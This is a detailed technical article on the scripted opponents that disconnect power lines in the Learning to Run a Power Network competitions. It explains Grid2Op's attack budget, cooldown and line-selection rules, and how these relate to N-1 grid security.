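# Opponents that disconnect power lines in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

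## The grid, the competition and the reason for an opponent

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which participants write programs that operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage network, started the series in 2019 and has since organised it with universities, other grid operators and research institutes. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, the participant's program, called the agent, had to keep consumers supplied for a simulated week while the organisers' program, called the opponent, disconnected a power line about once a day. For decades, engineers have planned for the loss of a single line, because it can start a blackout.

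### How the loss of one line can black out a grid

Current heats a power line in proportion to the square of the current, and a hot conductor expands and sags. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for newcomers to the competition, explains that if too much power flows for too long, an overhead line may sag until current jumps to the ground, and a transformer or cable may fail outright. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, and it is safer to disconnect a line that stays above it.

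When a line is disconnected, power plants go on generating and consumers go on consuming, so the power it carried shifts to the remaining lines. How much each line takes on depends on the lines' resistance, and no operator can set it directly. If two identical parallel lines are each at 60% of their limit and one fails, the other has to carry 120% of its limit. If that line fails too, its load shifts to lines further away, which may have even less spare capacity. Engineers call such a sequence a cascading failure.

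Italy lost its power supply in this way on 28 September 2003. According to UCTE (2004), then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, a Swiss line tripped (disconnected automatically) at 03:01 after current jumped from it to a tree, and several attempts to reconnect it failed. Its load shifted to other lines, overloading a nearby one over the San Bernardino pass. The system could withstand that overload for only 15 minutes, according to Swissinfo's report on the investigation. Italy had cut its imports by 03:21, but UCTE judged that this and the Swiss countermeasures were not enough. At 03:25 the second line tripped, probably because it had overheated and sagged into a tree. The remaining connections to Italy then tripped almost simultaneously. About 55 million people lost power, some for up to 18 hours.

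The competition's simulator, an open-source Python package named Grid2Op, reproduces this mechanism with a few rules. They depend mainly on line loading, written rho, which Grid2Op's source code defines as the current in a line divided by the line's thermal limit. A line is overloaded when rho is above 1. Under the rules on *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the robustness track's official CodaLab page, the simulator disconnects a line after it has been overloaded for a few five-minute steps (two according to the text, three according to the list of parameters). If the current exceeds twice the thermal limit, the simulator disconnects the line immediately. Each disconnection shifts flow to other lines, and on a heavily loaded grid a whole cascade can happen within a single step. The game is over when some consumers receive no power, when more than one power plant is disconnected from the grid,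 or when the grid splits into separate islands.

The simulator leaves out much that matters on a real grid, so the competition is about line loading. Kelly and colleagues note that the environment, not the agent, manages voltage and the balance between generation and demand, and that the simulator omits the millisecond reactions of protection equipment.

### What the agent can do about an overload

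The cheapest remedy is a topology action, in which the agent switches a line in or out or rearranges the connections inside a substation, a point where lines, power plants and consumers meet. If the agent splits a substation into two electrically separate halves, current that used to pass straight through takes another path, which can relieve an overloaded line without any new equipment. *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020), a presentation of the competition by RTE's lead AI scientist, lists such changes as free and available all over the grid. Kelly and colleagues think that real operators use them less than they could because there are too many combinations to simulate and people fall back on experience.

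The agent can also redispatch, raising the output of some power plants and lowering that of others. The grid operator has to pay both sets of producers for this, and the competition set the cost at twice the market price of the energy moved. Operators in a real control room can disconnect consumers on purpose as a last resort, but the competition did not give agents this option.

An agent may change only one line and one substation per step, and must then wait three steps before changing the same one again. A remedy that involves four substations therefore takes four steps, or twenty minutes, while an overloaded line lasts only two or three steps. The agent runs out of time unless its first changes bring the loading down. This is one reason to keep the grid in good order before a line is lost.

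*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' retrospective, reports more than 70,000 discrete actions and 40 continuous ones in the 2020 competition. These figures seem to describe the larger grid used in the competition's other track, because the robustness grid had only 22 generators. The smaller grid still offered far more combinations than an agent could try one by one. Before acting, the agent could simulate an action's effect on a forecast of the next step, but the forecast did not reveal upcoming attacks.

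### N-1 security

The standard rule against cascades is N-1 security: of the N elements that make up the grid, any one may fail and the rest must still cope. Operators differ in how they read the rule. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, the part of the simulator's documentation that deals with opponents, starts from a list of possible losses, usually all lines and transformers, and builds up the definition in stages:

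- A grid is "in security" if no equipment exceeds its threshold, which in Grid2Op mostly means that every line has a rho below 1.
- It is N-1 secure if it would still be in security after any one loss on the list.
- It is N-1 secure with corrective actions if, for each loss on the list, at least one quick action would bring it back into security. Doing nothing counts as an action.
- It is N-1 secure across a time interval if, for each loss on the list and whenever in the interval it occurs, some series of corrective actions would keep the grid in security until the interval ends.

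The two parallel lines at 60% are in security but not N-1 secure, because losing one would load the other to 120%. If the operator could then bring the surviving line down to 95% by opening a switch elsewhere, the pair would be N-1 secure with corrective actions. To meet the stricter standard of N-1 security without corrective actions, the operator has to act preventively and reduce the flow while both lines still work.

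Checking security over a time interval can reveal problems that a series of snapshots misses. Grid2Op's developers give the example of a battery that has to discharge to relieve the grid after a line is lost. The battery can do this at any given step, so each snapshot passes, but the grid is insecure over the interval if the line stays out for longer than the stored energy lasts. Where no action or device changes the state of the grid, checking each step separately is enough.

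Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, give the robustness track a task they call the continuous N-1 problem. The agent must keep the grid running over a time horizon despite the untimely loss of an element, and the grid's state when the loss occurs must remain workable for the hours that follow.

An opponent can test whether a grid meets the definition by disconnecting each line on the list in turn and keeping it out while the agent responds. If the agent copes every time, its moves are the corrective actions that the definition requires. If it fails, such actions may still exist, because a better agent might have found them. The Grid2Op documentation describes a hypothetical "oracle opponent" that always picks the worst line for the agent being tested, so that surviving its single attack would be as good as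 surviving them all. Grid2Op's developers say such an opponent is very hard to find, so they used rules of thumb to guess which disconnection would do the most harm.

The competition was also more lenient than the documentation's definition of N-1 security, which allows no overloads. An agent could let a line run above its limit without penalty if it cleared the overload within about ten minutes. It could therefore finish a week under attack without having kept the grid N-1 secure.

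### The 2020 robustness track

The first L2RPN competition, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations to test whether reinforcement learning could control power flows at all. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its errors would be unacceptable on a real grid, so the organisers built Grid2Op to simulate one. Two competitions followed in 2020, one at the World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI) and one at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to L2RPN's *Competitions*, the NeurIPS competition had separate tracks for robustness, meaning unexpected line losses, and adaptability, meaning a changing share of renewable energy. Google Research, University College London, the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States and IQT Labs sponsored it alongside RTE.

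The robustness track used about a third of the IEEE 118 grid, a synthetic network with 118 substations that power engineers use as a standard test case. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, this section had 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. Some of the loads represent connections to the rest of the original grid, and power can flow in or out through them.

Each step simulated five minutes, so a week took 2,016 steps. Participants could download training data equivalent to 48 years of operation, or 240 years in the large version. They submitted code, which the organisers ran on 24 hidden one-week scenarios with new weather, demand and maintenance. The organisers had picked these scenarios by hand, two for each month of the year, to cover different kinds and degrees of difficulty. They disclosed the opponent in advance and included it in the training environment,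 so participants could practise against it as often as they liked.

The score began as a sum of money. While the grid was running, the agent paid for the energy that the lines lost as heat and for any redispatch. After a blackout it paid for all the electricity that consumers did not receive until the end of the week, at more than the market price, and this last item dwarfed the others. The organisers then converted the cost of each scenario to a scale with four fixed points:

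| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| -100 | Blackout at the very start |
| 0 | Same cost as an agent that does nothing |
| 80 | Scenario completed, with ordinary operating costs |
| 100 | Scenario completed, with operating costs 20% lower |

Between these points the scale is linear in cost. Suppose the do-nothing agent fails after one day of the week and another agent fails after four. The second agent has halved the blackout from six days to three, so with steady demand it scores about 40. This score does not directly show how long the agent survived, which was four days in seven, or 57% of the week.

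The leaderboard showed the average over the 24 scenarios, so agents with very different records could have the same score. An agent that finishes half the weeks and does no better than the do-nothing agent in the others averages 40, as does one that fails halfway through every week. Below zero, an agent can lose many points by failing only slightly earlier. If the do-nothing agent lasts only ten steps, an agent that fails two steps earlier scores -20, and Marot and colleagues later conceded that agents had sometimes lost up to 20 points over a few steps. In weeks that the do-nothing agent survives, an agent that also survives can gain points only by cutting energy losses. The organisers warned from the start that 100 might be out of reach and that any positive score was good.

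### Why the organisers added an opponent

To check N-1 security, grid operators take a forecast for the coming hours, remove one line from the model, compute the flows, and repeat this for each line. Omnes and colleagues argue that this routine is reaching its limits. Ageing grids run closer to capacity, extreme weather may become more frequent, and operators are moving from a forecast every three hours to one every 15 minutes. There are too many combinations of lost line and time to compute them all in real time.

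Computing time was similarly short in the competition. A submission had 30 minutes to play all 24 weeks, which leaves about 37 milliseconds per step for an agent that survives to the end. The organisers' fast simulator ran about 618 steps per second on a desktop computer with a grid of this size. At that speed, an agent could run roughly two dozen trial calculations per step, too few to test the loss of each of the 59 lines. Finding a remedy for each loss would have taken many more.

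The organisers therefore hoped to move this work into training. In adversarial training, an agent practises in a simulation where an opponent attacks it. The agent experiences thousands of line losses before it controls a grid, and its reward falls when it copes badly. If it learns which states of the grid are fragile and which actions make them safe, it can later react almost immediately, without simulating every possible loss. Omnes and colleagues wanted the agent to learn "offline", during training, what operators now have to compute "online", while the grid is running.

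The CodaLab description of the track also suggested thinking of the attacks as cyber-attacks. Unlike lightning or a falling tree, a hostile attacker looks for the line whose loss will do the most harm. An unrestricted opponent would have made the game pointless, because it could disconnect every line to a town and end the run whatever the agent did. The organisers therefore limited where, how often and for how long it could attack.

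The WCCI competition earlier in 2020 also provided a comparison. Its grid had the same numbers of substations, lines, generators and loads, but there was no opponent. Marot and colleagues write that the two competitions "differ only by the introduction of an opponent", while Omnes and colleagues say more cautiously that the opponent was the only major difference.

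## The rules that limit an attack

Cutting off a whole town would be a sure win for the opponent, and Grid2Op's developers considered it unfair. Omnes and colleagues add that an opponent free to cut a line at every step would create a problem far from reality and probably without a solution. For the 2020 robustness track they set five limits:

- **One line.** Each attack disconnects a single line.
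- **Ten attackable lines.** The other 49 lines on the grid are out of the opponent's reach.
- **Four hours.** An attack lasts 48 steps, during which the agent cannot reconnect the line.
- **One attack per 24 hours.** The setting behind this limit is the cooldown, 288 steps long.
- **A budget.** The opponent pays for its attacks from an allowance that grows at every step.

The opponent could attack only the ten lines that already went out of service for maintenance in the scenarios. Omnes and colleagues chose these lines to limit the difficulty, since agents already had to cope with losing them. The choice probably also prevents attacks from cutting off consumers directly, because if one of the ten were a town's only supply, routine maintenance would end the run.

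An attack lasts four hours, whereas the agent can reconnect a line that tripped because of an overload after 12 steps, or one hour, according to CodaLab's list of parameters. The limit of one line applies only to the opponent, so another line may already be out for maintenance or have tripped when the attack comes.

### The order of events in a step

The agent and the opponent both act within the same five-minute step, but the opponent acts last. In the current source code of Grid2Op, a step runs as follows:

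1. The agent submits an action. If the action breaks the rules, the simulator replaces it with no action.
2. The simulator reads the new demand, generation and maintenance, and works out any redispatch.
3. The opponent's budget grows by a fixed amount.
4. If an attack is under way, it continues. If the cooldown forbids a new one, nothing happens. Otherwise the opponent receives information about the grid and may propose an attack.
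5. The simulator checks the proposal. If the attack would last longer than the maximum or cost more than the budget holds, no attack takes place, and the opponent learns at its next turn that it failed.
6. The simulator applies the attack on top of the agent's action and blocks the line from reconnection.
7. The simulator calculates the power flows, disconnects lines that have been overloaded for too long, and sends the agent a new observation.

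The agent therefore learns of an attack only after the power has shifted to other lines. It still has time to relieve a moderate overload. But if the shift pushes a line above twice its thermal limit, that line trips before the agent can act again, so only action taken before the attack could have helped.

After the 48 steps, the simulator lifts the block but does not reconnect the line. The agent has to reconnect it, which uses the one line change the rules allow in that step.

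### What the opponent can see

According to Omnes and colleagues, the opponent has access to the same observation as the agent. Besides the latest observation, the Grid2Op simulator gives the opponent the action the agent has just chosen, the changes in demand, generation and maintenance that are about to take effect, the opponent's remaining budget, and whether its last attack failed.

The agent sees the complete current state of the grid, as Marot and colleagues describe, but has only a forecast of the next step. A clever opponent could exploit this by waiting until the agent reroutes power onto a line and cutting that line in the same step.

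The code that Grid2Op publishes for the 2020 opponent uses only two facts: which attackable lines are in service and how heavily loaded they were in the last observation. It then picks one of those lines at random, favouring lines that are more loaded than usual. The statement by Omnes and colleagues is therefore accurate for the opponent they used, although the simulator would let another opponent use more information.

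In training, participants could also read a diagnostic record that the simulator returns after every step, which lists the attacked line and how much longer the attack will last. An agent that counted past attacks could work out when a new one was impossible.

### What an attack costs

The published configuration gives the opponent an initial budget of 144 and adds 0.16667 at each step. Over a day of 288 steps, the additions come to 48, which is also the length of one attack in steps. Omnes and colleagues, however, write that the cost of any attack is fixed at 1. If a whole attack cost 1, the initial budget would cover 144 attacks and each further day would add enough for 48 more, so the budget would hardly limit the opponent.

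Grid2Op's source code calculates the cost of an attack as the total number of lines and substations it affects. Disconnecting one line costs 1, as in the organisers' paper, but the simulator applies this cost at every step of the attack. A four-hour attack on one line therefore costs 48 in total.

Before an attack starts, the simulator multiplies the cost per step by the duration and checks that the opponent's current budget covers the total. It doesn't count the income that will arrive during the attack, so the opponent needs 48 to start a 48-step attack that costs 1 per step. While the attack runs, the opponent receives 0.16667 per step, so its budget falls by about 0.83 per step, or 40 in total.

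According to a comment in the configuration, the figure of 0.16667 is the attack duration divided by the cooldown, 48/288, plus a tiny margin against rounding errors. The organisers evidently meant the budget to grow by enough for one attack a day.

### Why the cooldown is the limit that matters

The opponent starts the week with a budget of 144, enough for three attacks. The budget then grows each day by the amount one attack uses, so the opponent can't run out as long as the cooldown limits it to one attack a day.

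The proof takes two lines. Suppose the opponent is about to start its Nth attack at step t, having paid for the previous N − 1. Its budget is then

budget = 144 + 0.16667 × t − 48 × (N − 1).

In the 2020 configuration, the cooldown limits the opponent and the budget has no effect. The cooldown prevents the Nth attack from starting before step 288 × (N − 1). By then the opponent has received at least 48 × (N − 1) in income, which covers the cost of the earlier attacks. The budget is therefore never below 144 when an attack begins, three times what the attack requires.

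The overlap may have a historical reason. An apparently older edition of the documentation on Grid2Op's beta site lists a budget for the opponent but no attack duration or cooldown. In a version without those two settings, only the budget would have limited the number of attacks.

The cooldown limits the opponent to an average of one attack a day but does not guarantee a full day between two attacks. In the code, a counter starts at 288 and falls by one at each step until it reaches zero. Each attack adds 288, and the opponent may attack again once the last attack is over and the counter is back to 288 or less. The documentation's description of the cooldown as the minimum time between two attacks is therefore only approximately correct.

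If the opponent strikes at 23:00 on the first day, the attack lasts until 03:00, and by then the counter already permits another one. The opponent could cut a second line immediately, which would put the grid under attack for eight hours in a row. The formal definition by Omnes and colleagues also allows this, because it divides the scenario into 24-hour periods with one attack in each and requires only that one attack end before the next begins.

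The first attack can also come at the first real step, earlier than the configuration indicates. According to a comment beside the initial budget, the opponent need not attack immediately and "can attack starting at midday the first day". Scenarios start at midnight, and midday is 144 steps later, so whoever wrote the comment may have treated the budget of 144 as a number of steps. The code doesn't enforce this delay. At the first real step, the opponent's budget is already more than 48, and the cooldown counter, which has just dropped to 287, allows an attack.

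An initial budget of 24 would have matched the comment, because the opponent would have gained the other 24 it needed by midday. Even then, many of the first attacks would have come at exactly midday instead of being spread evenly over the afternoon. About half of the 2020 opponent's randomly chosen starting times fall before midday, and when the simulator rejects an attack because it exceeds the budget, the opponent tries again at every following step. In all of those cases, it would have attacked as soon as its budget was large enough, at midday.

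The competition ran on Grid2Op 1.2.2, but the source code on the documentation site is from a later version, so details such as the counter's starting value may have been different in 2020. Either way, the budget would have been ample, because it covered three attacks at the start and grew by enough for one more each day.

### What happens if one limit is loosened

The budget starts to matter when someone changes the other settings. The table applies the current code to a hypothetical opponent that attacks one line as soon as the rules allow, over a week of 2,016 steps. It omits any attack that could start only at the last step. The 2020 opponent waits for a random moment, so it would attack somewhat less often in some of these cases.

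| Settings | Attacks in a week | Hours under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 configuration | 7 | 28 |
| Initial budget and income doubled | 7 | 28 |
| Cooldown halved to 12 hours | 9 | 36 |
| No cooldown | 9 | 36 |
| Attacks doubled to 8 hours | 4 | 32 |
| Cooldown halved, income doubled | 14 | 56 |
| Attacks doubled to 8 hours, income doubled | 7 | 56 |

Increasing the budget alone changes nothing, because the cooldown still allows only one attack a day. Shortening the cooldown alone adds just two attacks, because once the opponent has spent its initial budget, it gains only enough for one attack a day. The shorter cooldown mainly affects timing. Without any cooldown, the opponent could launch its first three attacks back to back and keep a line disconnected from midnight to midday.

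Longer attacks use more of the opponent's budget, so it has to save up for them. An eight-hour attack uses 96 units, which take two days to accumulate. After the first two attacks, the opponent can attack only once every two days, and the total time under attack rises by only four hours. Longer attacks still make the agent's task harder in one respect, because it must keep the weakened grid running through a longer period of changing demand. To double the total time under attack, the organisers would also have had to increase the rate at which the budget grows.

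Grid2Op's examples for other grids instead start the opponent with no budget and add 0.5 per step. The opponent must therefore wait 96 steps, or eight hours, before its first attack, a delay the developers intend as a short grace period for the agent. After that, it gains three times the budget it needs for one attack a day, so the cooldown is again the only effective limit. One of these examples adds an opponent with 23 attackable lines to the larger grid of the adaptability track, which had no opponent in the competition.

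Allowing more than one line per attack would be a far more drastic change. The simulator enforces the duration, cooldown and budget for every opponent, but in the current code the one-line limit and the list of ten lines are part of the 2020 opponent's own program. A different opponent could propose disconnecting several lines at once, and the simulator would check only the attack's duration and whether it fits the budget.

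The budget would not give the agent much protection. Disconnecting three lines for four hours uses 144, which is the whole initial allowance, so the opponent could do it at the first step. Disconnecting all 59 lines for a single step uses only 59, and one step without supply is enough to end the run. With this allowance, the agent's real protection was that the organisers had written an opponent that never tries such unfair attacks, although the developers present the budget as the safeguard against them.

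Grid2Op also contains opponents that relax the 2020 limits. One varies the length of its attacks, with a default average of four hours and a minimum of two. Another combines several such opponents, each with its own list of lines in a different area of the grid, so an agent can lose more than one line at once.

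## How scripted opponents choose the time and the line

Within these limits, an opponent must choose when to attack and which line to cut. The opponents that come with Grid2Op are all scripted, meaning that each follows a fixed, hand-written rule, usually with some randomness. But the organisers began by defining the best possible opponent.

### The ideal opponent and the oracle

Omnes and colleagues treat the test as a game between two programs with opposite goals. Each program has a policy, a rule that determines what it does in any state of the grid. If π is the agent's policy, ψ the opponent's, and R_t the agent's reward at step t, the best policies π\* and ψ\* solve two equations at once:

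π\* = argmax over π of E[ Σ R_t | π, ψ\* ]

ψ\* = argmin over ψ of E[ Σ R_t | π\*, ψ ]

The sums run over all the steps of a scenario, and E is the expected value. The agent picks the policy that earns the most reward on average against the best opponent, while the opponent picks the policy that minimizes the best agent's average reward. Both can use only policies that the rules allow.

By the second equation, π\* is robust to every other opponent if it is robust to ψ\*, because any other opponent would leave it with at least as much reward on average. Omnes and colleagues conclude that the same holds for every agent, but this does not follow. Suppose π\* copes easily with the loss of a certain line, so ψ\* never attacks that line. A weaker agent could survive ψ\* for weeks and still black out the first time it lost the line.

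To test a particular agent, the organisers would need the worst opponent for that agent, which Grid2Op's documentation calls the "oracle opponent". Before attacking, it would simulate cutting each attackable line in turn, let the agent respond, and record whether the grid stayed within its limits. It would then attack the line whose loss did the most harm in these simulations.

If the time of the attack is already fixed, the oracle only has to choose the line. With ten attackable lines, it simulates the rest of the week ten times, which takes at most about half a minute on the organisers' fast simulator, plus the agent's own computing time. If the oracle also chooses the time, a single attack could start at any of 2,016 steps on any of the ten lines, and simulating every option to the end of the week would take about nine hours. With one attack a day, there are 2,880 options for each day.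 Because earlier attacks change the effect of later ones, the oracle would have to compare plans for the whole week, and there are more than 10²⁴ of them.

The organisers also had to choose an opponent before seeing the agents it would face. They considered training one, but according to Omnes and colleagues, this would have required reliable and diverse agents to train it against. The organisers therefore wrote a rule by hand and accepted that it would probably differ from ψ\*.

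### Dangerous attacks, evenly spread

The organisers wanted this rule to make the attacks as dangerous as possible and to spread them fairly evenly across the attackable lines. Omnes and colleagues added the second aim to keep the attacks realistic and to stop participants from predicting them too easily. The two aims can conflict, because an opponent designed only to do harm might cut the same critical line every day.

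To express the compromise, Omnes and colleagues add a penalty to the opponent's equation:

ψ\* = argmin over ψ of E[ Σ R_t + μ × δ | π\*, ψ ]

Here δ is the difference between the number of attacks on the most attacked line and on the least attacked line during a scenario. The opponent aims to minimize the whole expression, so μ sets the penalty for uneven attacks. Seven attacks give a δ of 7 if they all hit one line and 1 if they hit seven different lines. The opponent would therefore concentrate on one line only if that reduced the agent's reward by over 6μ more than spreading the attacks would.

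The paper gives no value for μ, and the organisers used the equation as a guide for writing a rule rather than solving it. A rule that draws a line at random each day meets the second aim only in the long run. Even if all ten lines are equally likely, the chance that a week's seven attacks hit seven different lines is 6%, and any given line escapes attack in almost half of weeks. Over the 24 weeks of the competition's test, a surviving agent faces about 168 attacks, or roughly 17 per line, so differences in how often each line is attacked matter less.

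An opponent could achieve a δ of 1 every week by working through a shuffled list of the lines. But an agent could then rule out each line after it was hit, and by the seventh day it would know that the next attack had to be on one of the remaining four.

### RandomLineOpponent

Grid2Op's simplest attacking opponent, RandomLineOpponent, receives a list of lines and picks one that is currently in service. In the source code, each of these lines is equally likely to be picked, although the developers write in the documentation that the choice is not uniform. If all the listed lines are out of service, the opponent does nothing.

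RandomLineOpponent proposes an attack whenever the simulator allows one, so the budget and the cooldown determine when it attacks. With the documentation's example settings, the first attack comes after the eight-hour grace period. The cooldown counter has partly run down by then, so the second attack comes exactly one day after the start of the scenario. Each later attack comes 24 hours after the previous one. If the scenario starts at midnight, the opponent attacks at 08:00 on the first day and at midnight from then on. The opponent chooses the line at random, but an agent could learn to prepare the grid for an attack at midnight.

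### WeightedRandomOpponent

For the 2020 robustness track, the organisers used WeightedRandomOpponent, which randomises the time as well. Omnes and colleagues define it as picking one moment in each 24-hour period, with every step equally likely. The code comes close to this, drawing a number from 1 to 288 as soon as the cooldown permits a new attack and then counting down to the attack. Successive attacks can start anywhere from four to almost 48 hours apart.

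This timing is still partly predictable. At the start of the day, the chance of an attack in the next step is 1 in 288. If no attack has come yet, the chance rises to 1 in 144 at noon and 1 in 12 at 23:00, and an attack is certain when only one step is left. After a morning attack, the agent is safe from another until midnight. A participant could have written an agent that ran the grid more cautiously late in a day with no attack so far.

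When the moment comes, the opponent calculates a weight for each attackable line in service:

weight = current line loading / usual line loading

A line's chance of attack is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The usual loading, listed as a normaliser in the configuration, is an average the organisers calculated beforehand. In Grid2Op's published configuration, it is 0.6 for the line between substations 48 and 50, 0.2 for the line between substations 39 and 41, and from 0.3 to 0.55 for the other eight.

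Suppose line 48–50 is at 0.90, close to its limit, and line 39–41 is at 0.30, with plenty of room to spare. Both are carrying one and a half times their usual load, so both have a weight of 1.5:

0.90 / 0.6 = 1.5

0.30 / 0.2 = 1.5

If the other eight lines are at their usual loading, each has a weight of 1, and all ten weights add up to 11. The opponent then attacks each of those eight lines with a probability of 9.1%. It attacks line 48–50 and line 39–41 with a probability of 13.6% each, even though one is lightly loaded and the other is near its limit.

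The opponent is more likely to attack a line when that line is more loaded than usual. The statement by Omnes and colleagues that the most loaded lines "have a higher chance of being attacked" is therefore true of a single line over time, but not always of different lines at the same moment. If line 48–50 were at 0.50, its weight would be 0.83, and line 39–41 at 0.30 would be almost twice as likely to be attacked. If both lines were at their thermal limits, line 39–41 would be three times as likely to be attacked as line 48–50, because its usual load is much lower.

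The organisers accepted this to spread the attacks evenly. At usual loadings, the normalisers give every line 10% of the attacks. Without them, line 48–50 would receive 14.3% and line 39–41 only 4.8%.

The even spread depends on the agent, however, because the normalisers are fixed and an agent can reroute power. If the agent halves one line's usual loading and the other nine stay the same, that line's chance of attack falls from 10% to about 5%. A line that carries no power has zero weight, so the opponent never picks it. Two agents that play the same scenario can therefore face different attacks, even if the opponent draws the same random numbers.

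The weights affect only the choice of line. In terms of the organisers' first aim, the opponent tends to choose somewhat more dangerous lines but attacks at arbitrary times, regardless of strain on the grid. On average, a quarter of its attacks start between midnight and 06:00, when demand is usually low.

### GeometricOpponent

GeometricOpponent draws its complete attack timetable before the scenario begins. The waiting times follow a geometric distribution, which describes how long an event takes to happen when it has the same chance of happening at every step, so an agent can no longer work out that an attack is due.

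By default, the opponent attacks every 24 hours on average, for an average of four hours and a minimum of two. Grid2Op's source code converts these figures into rates, with 12 steps to the hour:

attack rate = 1 / (12 × (24 − 4)) = 1/240 per step

recovery rate = 1 / (12 × (4 − 2)) = 1/24 per step

The average wait after an attack ends is therefore 240 steps, or 20 hours. Each attack lasts a fixed 24 steps plus a random number of steps that averages another 24, so the average attack lasts four hours and the average cycle 24 hours. The developers compare the fixed part to the safety procedures after a real fault and the random part to the time needed for investigation and repairs.

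Once an attack has ended, the chance of a new one is 0.42% at every step, no matter how much time has passed. About 5% of the waits between attacks are no longer than an hour, and 30% are longer than a day. Roughly 13% of attacks last more than six hours, and 5% last more than eight. A week contains about seven attacks on average, but five to nine is common, so some weeks are harder than others by chance.

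GeometricOpponent would not work properly under the 2020 rules. About 36% of its attacks last longer than four hours, and the simulator would reject these. The 24-hour cooldown would also block attacks that closely follow another. Organisers who use this opponent have to loosen both limits so that its attacks can follow the timetable in frequency and length.

To choose a line, GeometricOpponent ranks the attackable lines in service by their current loading, from k = 0 for the least loaded to k = n − 1 for the most loaded of n lines. The chance of attack is proportional to

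r^(k / (n − 1))

where r is the ratio between the highest and the lowest probability, 4 by default. With ten lines, each step up the ranking multiplies the chance by the ninth root of 4, or about 1.167. The ten weights run from 1 to 4 and add up to about 22.0. The most loaded line is therefore attacked with a probability of 4/22.0, about 18%, and the least loaded with 1/22.0, about 4.5%. The three most loaded lines together receive 47% of the attacks.

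The table applies the three rules to the earlier example, in which the other eight lines are at their usual loading.

| Line | RandomLineOpponent | WeightedRandomOpponent | GeometricOpponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48–50, at 0.90 | 10% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| 39–41, at 0.30 | 10% | 13.6% | 4.5% to 6.2% |
| Each of the other eight | 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% to 15.6% |

(GeometricOpponent has a range for line 39–41 because two other lines are also at 0.30, and the order in which the program sorts them determines their ranks.)

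For GeometricOpponent, it is literally true that "the most loaded lines have a higher chance" of being attacked. But its attacks are spread less evenly, because a line that is heavily loaded all week stays near the top of the ranking and can receive up to four times as many attacks as the line at the bottom. The ratio r sets the balance between the organisers' two aims. All lines are equally likely to be attacked when r is 1, while the most loaded of ten lines would receive 40% of the attacks when r is 100.

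Ranking also discards the size of the differences. A line at 0.95 has the same 18% chance whether the next line is at 0.94 or at 0.40.

Unlike the oracle, these rules don't predict what will happen after the line is cut. Loading is a rough guide to danger, because cutting a line shifts more power onto other lines when it is heavily loaded than when it is lightly loaded. The danger also depends on whether the neighbouring lines have enough spare capacity. Losing a line at 90% may be harmless if several almost empty lines share its load, but if two parallel lines are each at 60%, losing one overloads the other. Loading is also relative to each line's own limit, so a large line at 30% may carry more power than a small one at 90%.

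### Attacks in several areas at once

GeometricOpponentMultiArea runs a separate GeometricOpponent in each area of the grid, each with its own lines and timetable, so attacks can overlap. According to the documentation, simultaneous attacks all last as long as the shortest one, but in Grid2Op's current source code, each area has its own counter and each attack runs for its own length.

At every step, the program adds up the attacks under way in all areas and submits the result to the simulator as a new one-step attack. This requires a very short cooldown in the simulator. With the 288-step cooldown used in 2020, the attack on a line would end after one step.

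With three areas and the default settings, each area is under attack for four hours in 24, or one sixth of the time. If the three timetables are independent, the grid is in one of these states at a random moment:

| Areas under attack | Share of the time | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 97 |
| One | 34.7% | 58 |
| Two | 6.9% | 12 |
| Three | 0.5% | 0.8 |

These figures slightly overstate the attacks in a real scenario, because a scenario always starts with no attack under way. The agent faces about 21 attacks a week instead of seven, and for about 12 or 13 hours it has to manage without two or three lines at once, which goes beyond N-1 security.

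Grid2Op also includes FromEpisodeDataOpponent, which repeats the attacks recorded in an earlier run so that researchers can test several agents against exactly the same disconnections. The developers recommend recording that run with an agent that does nothing, or at least one that leaves generation and consumption unchanged.

### Opponents in the competitions since 2020

The published configuration identifies the opponent the organisers used in 2020. For the later editions, matching the opponent to one of Grid2Op's classes relies partly on inference.

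| Edition | Grid | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020, robustness track | A third of the IEEE 118 grid | WeightedRandomOpponent: ten attackable lines, one four-hour attack a day |
| ICAPS 2021 | A third of the IEEE 118 grid | Ten attackable lines and a new rule for attack times; probably GeometricOpponent |
| WCCI 2022 | Enlarged grid with 186 lines | Unconfirmed |
| Delft 2023 | Same environment as in 2022 | Same as in 2022, unless the organisers changed the settings |
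| Île-de-France 2023 | 186 lines in three zones | An "adversarial agent"; probably GeometricOpponentMultiArea |

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) set out three principles for the opponent in the 2021 competition, which was held at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling. The opponent should not be so aggressive that the game becomes unrealistic or puts people off, it should be as unpredictable as possible, and it should be equally aggressive towards all participants. They wanted to prevent agents from learning and adapting to the opponent's habits, and the first improvement over 2020 that they list concerns the attack times. The opponent could again attack ten lines, according to a slide by Marot (2022).

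GeometricOpponent fits this description well. Its attack times do not depend on what the agent does, so with the same random numbers it would attack all participants at the same times. The copyright notice in its source file runs to 2021, while the one for WeightedRandomOpponent ends in 2020. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show whether the organisers kept the default settings.

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 competition's grid, which has 186 lines, 62 generators and seven batteries, and its scenarios, which have very little fossil-fuel generation. Delft University of Technology ran a closely related edition from June 2023 (CodaLab, *L2RPN Delft 2023*, 2023). TU Delft's presentation names the 2022 environment as the one it used, and the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies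 with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) covers both editions in one section.

RTE organised another competition in 2023 with the Île-de-France region, and Artelys won it. The company's *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains that an adversarial agent caused unexpected line failures and that the organisers divided the grid into three connected zones in which an agent could act independently. An opponent with a separate list of lines for each zone would suit this layout. Artelys illustrates its own agent's behaviour with the failure of line 48–50, which has the same name as one of the ten lines that could be attacked in 2020.

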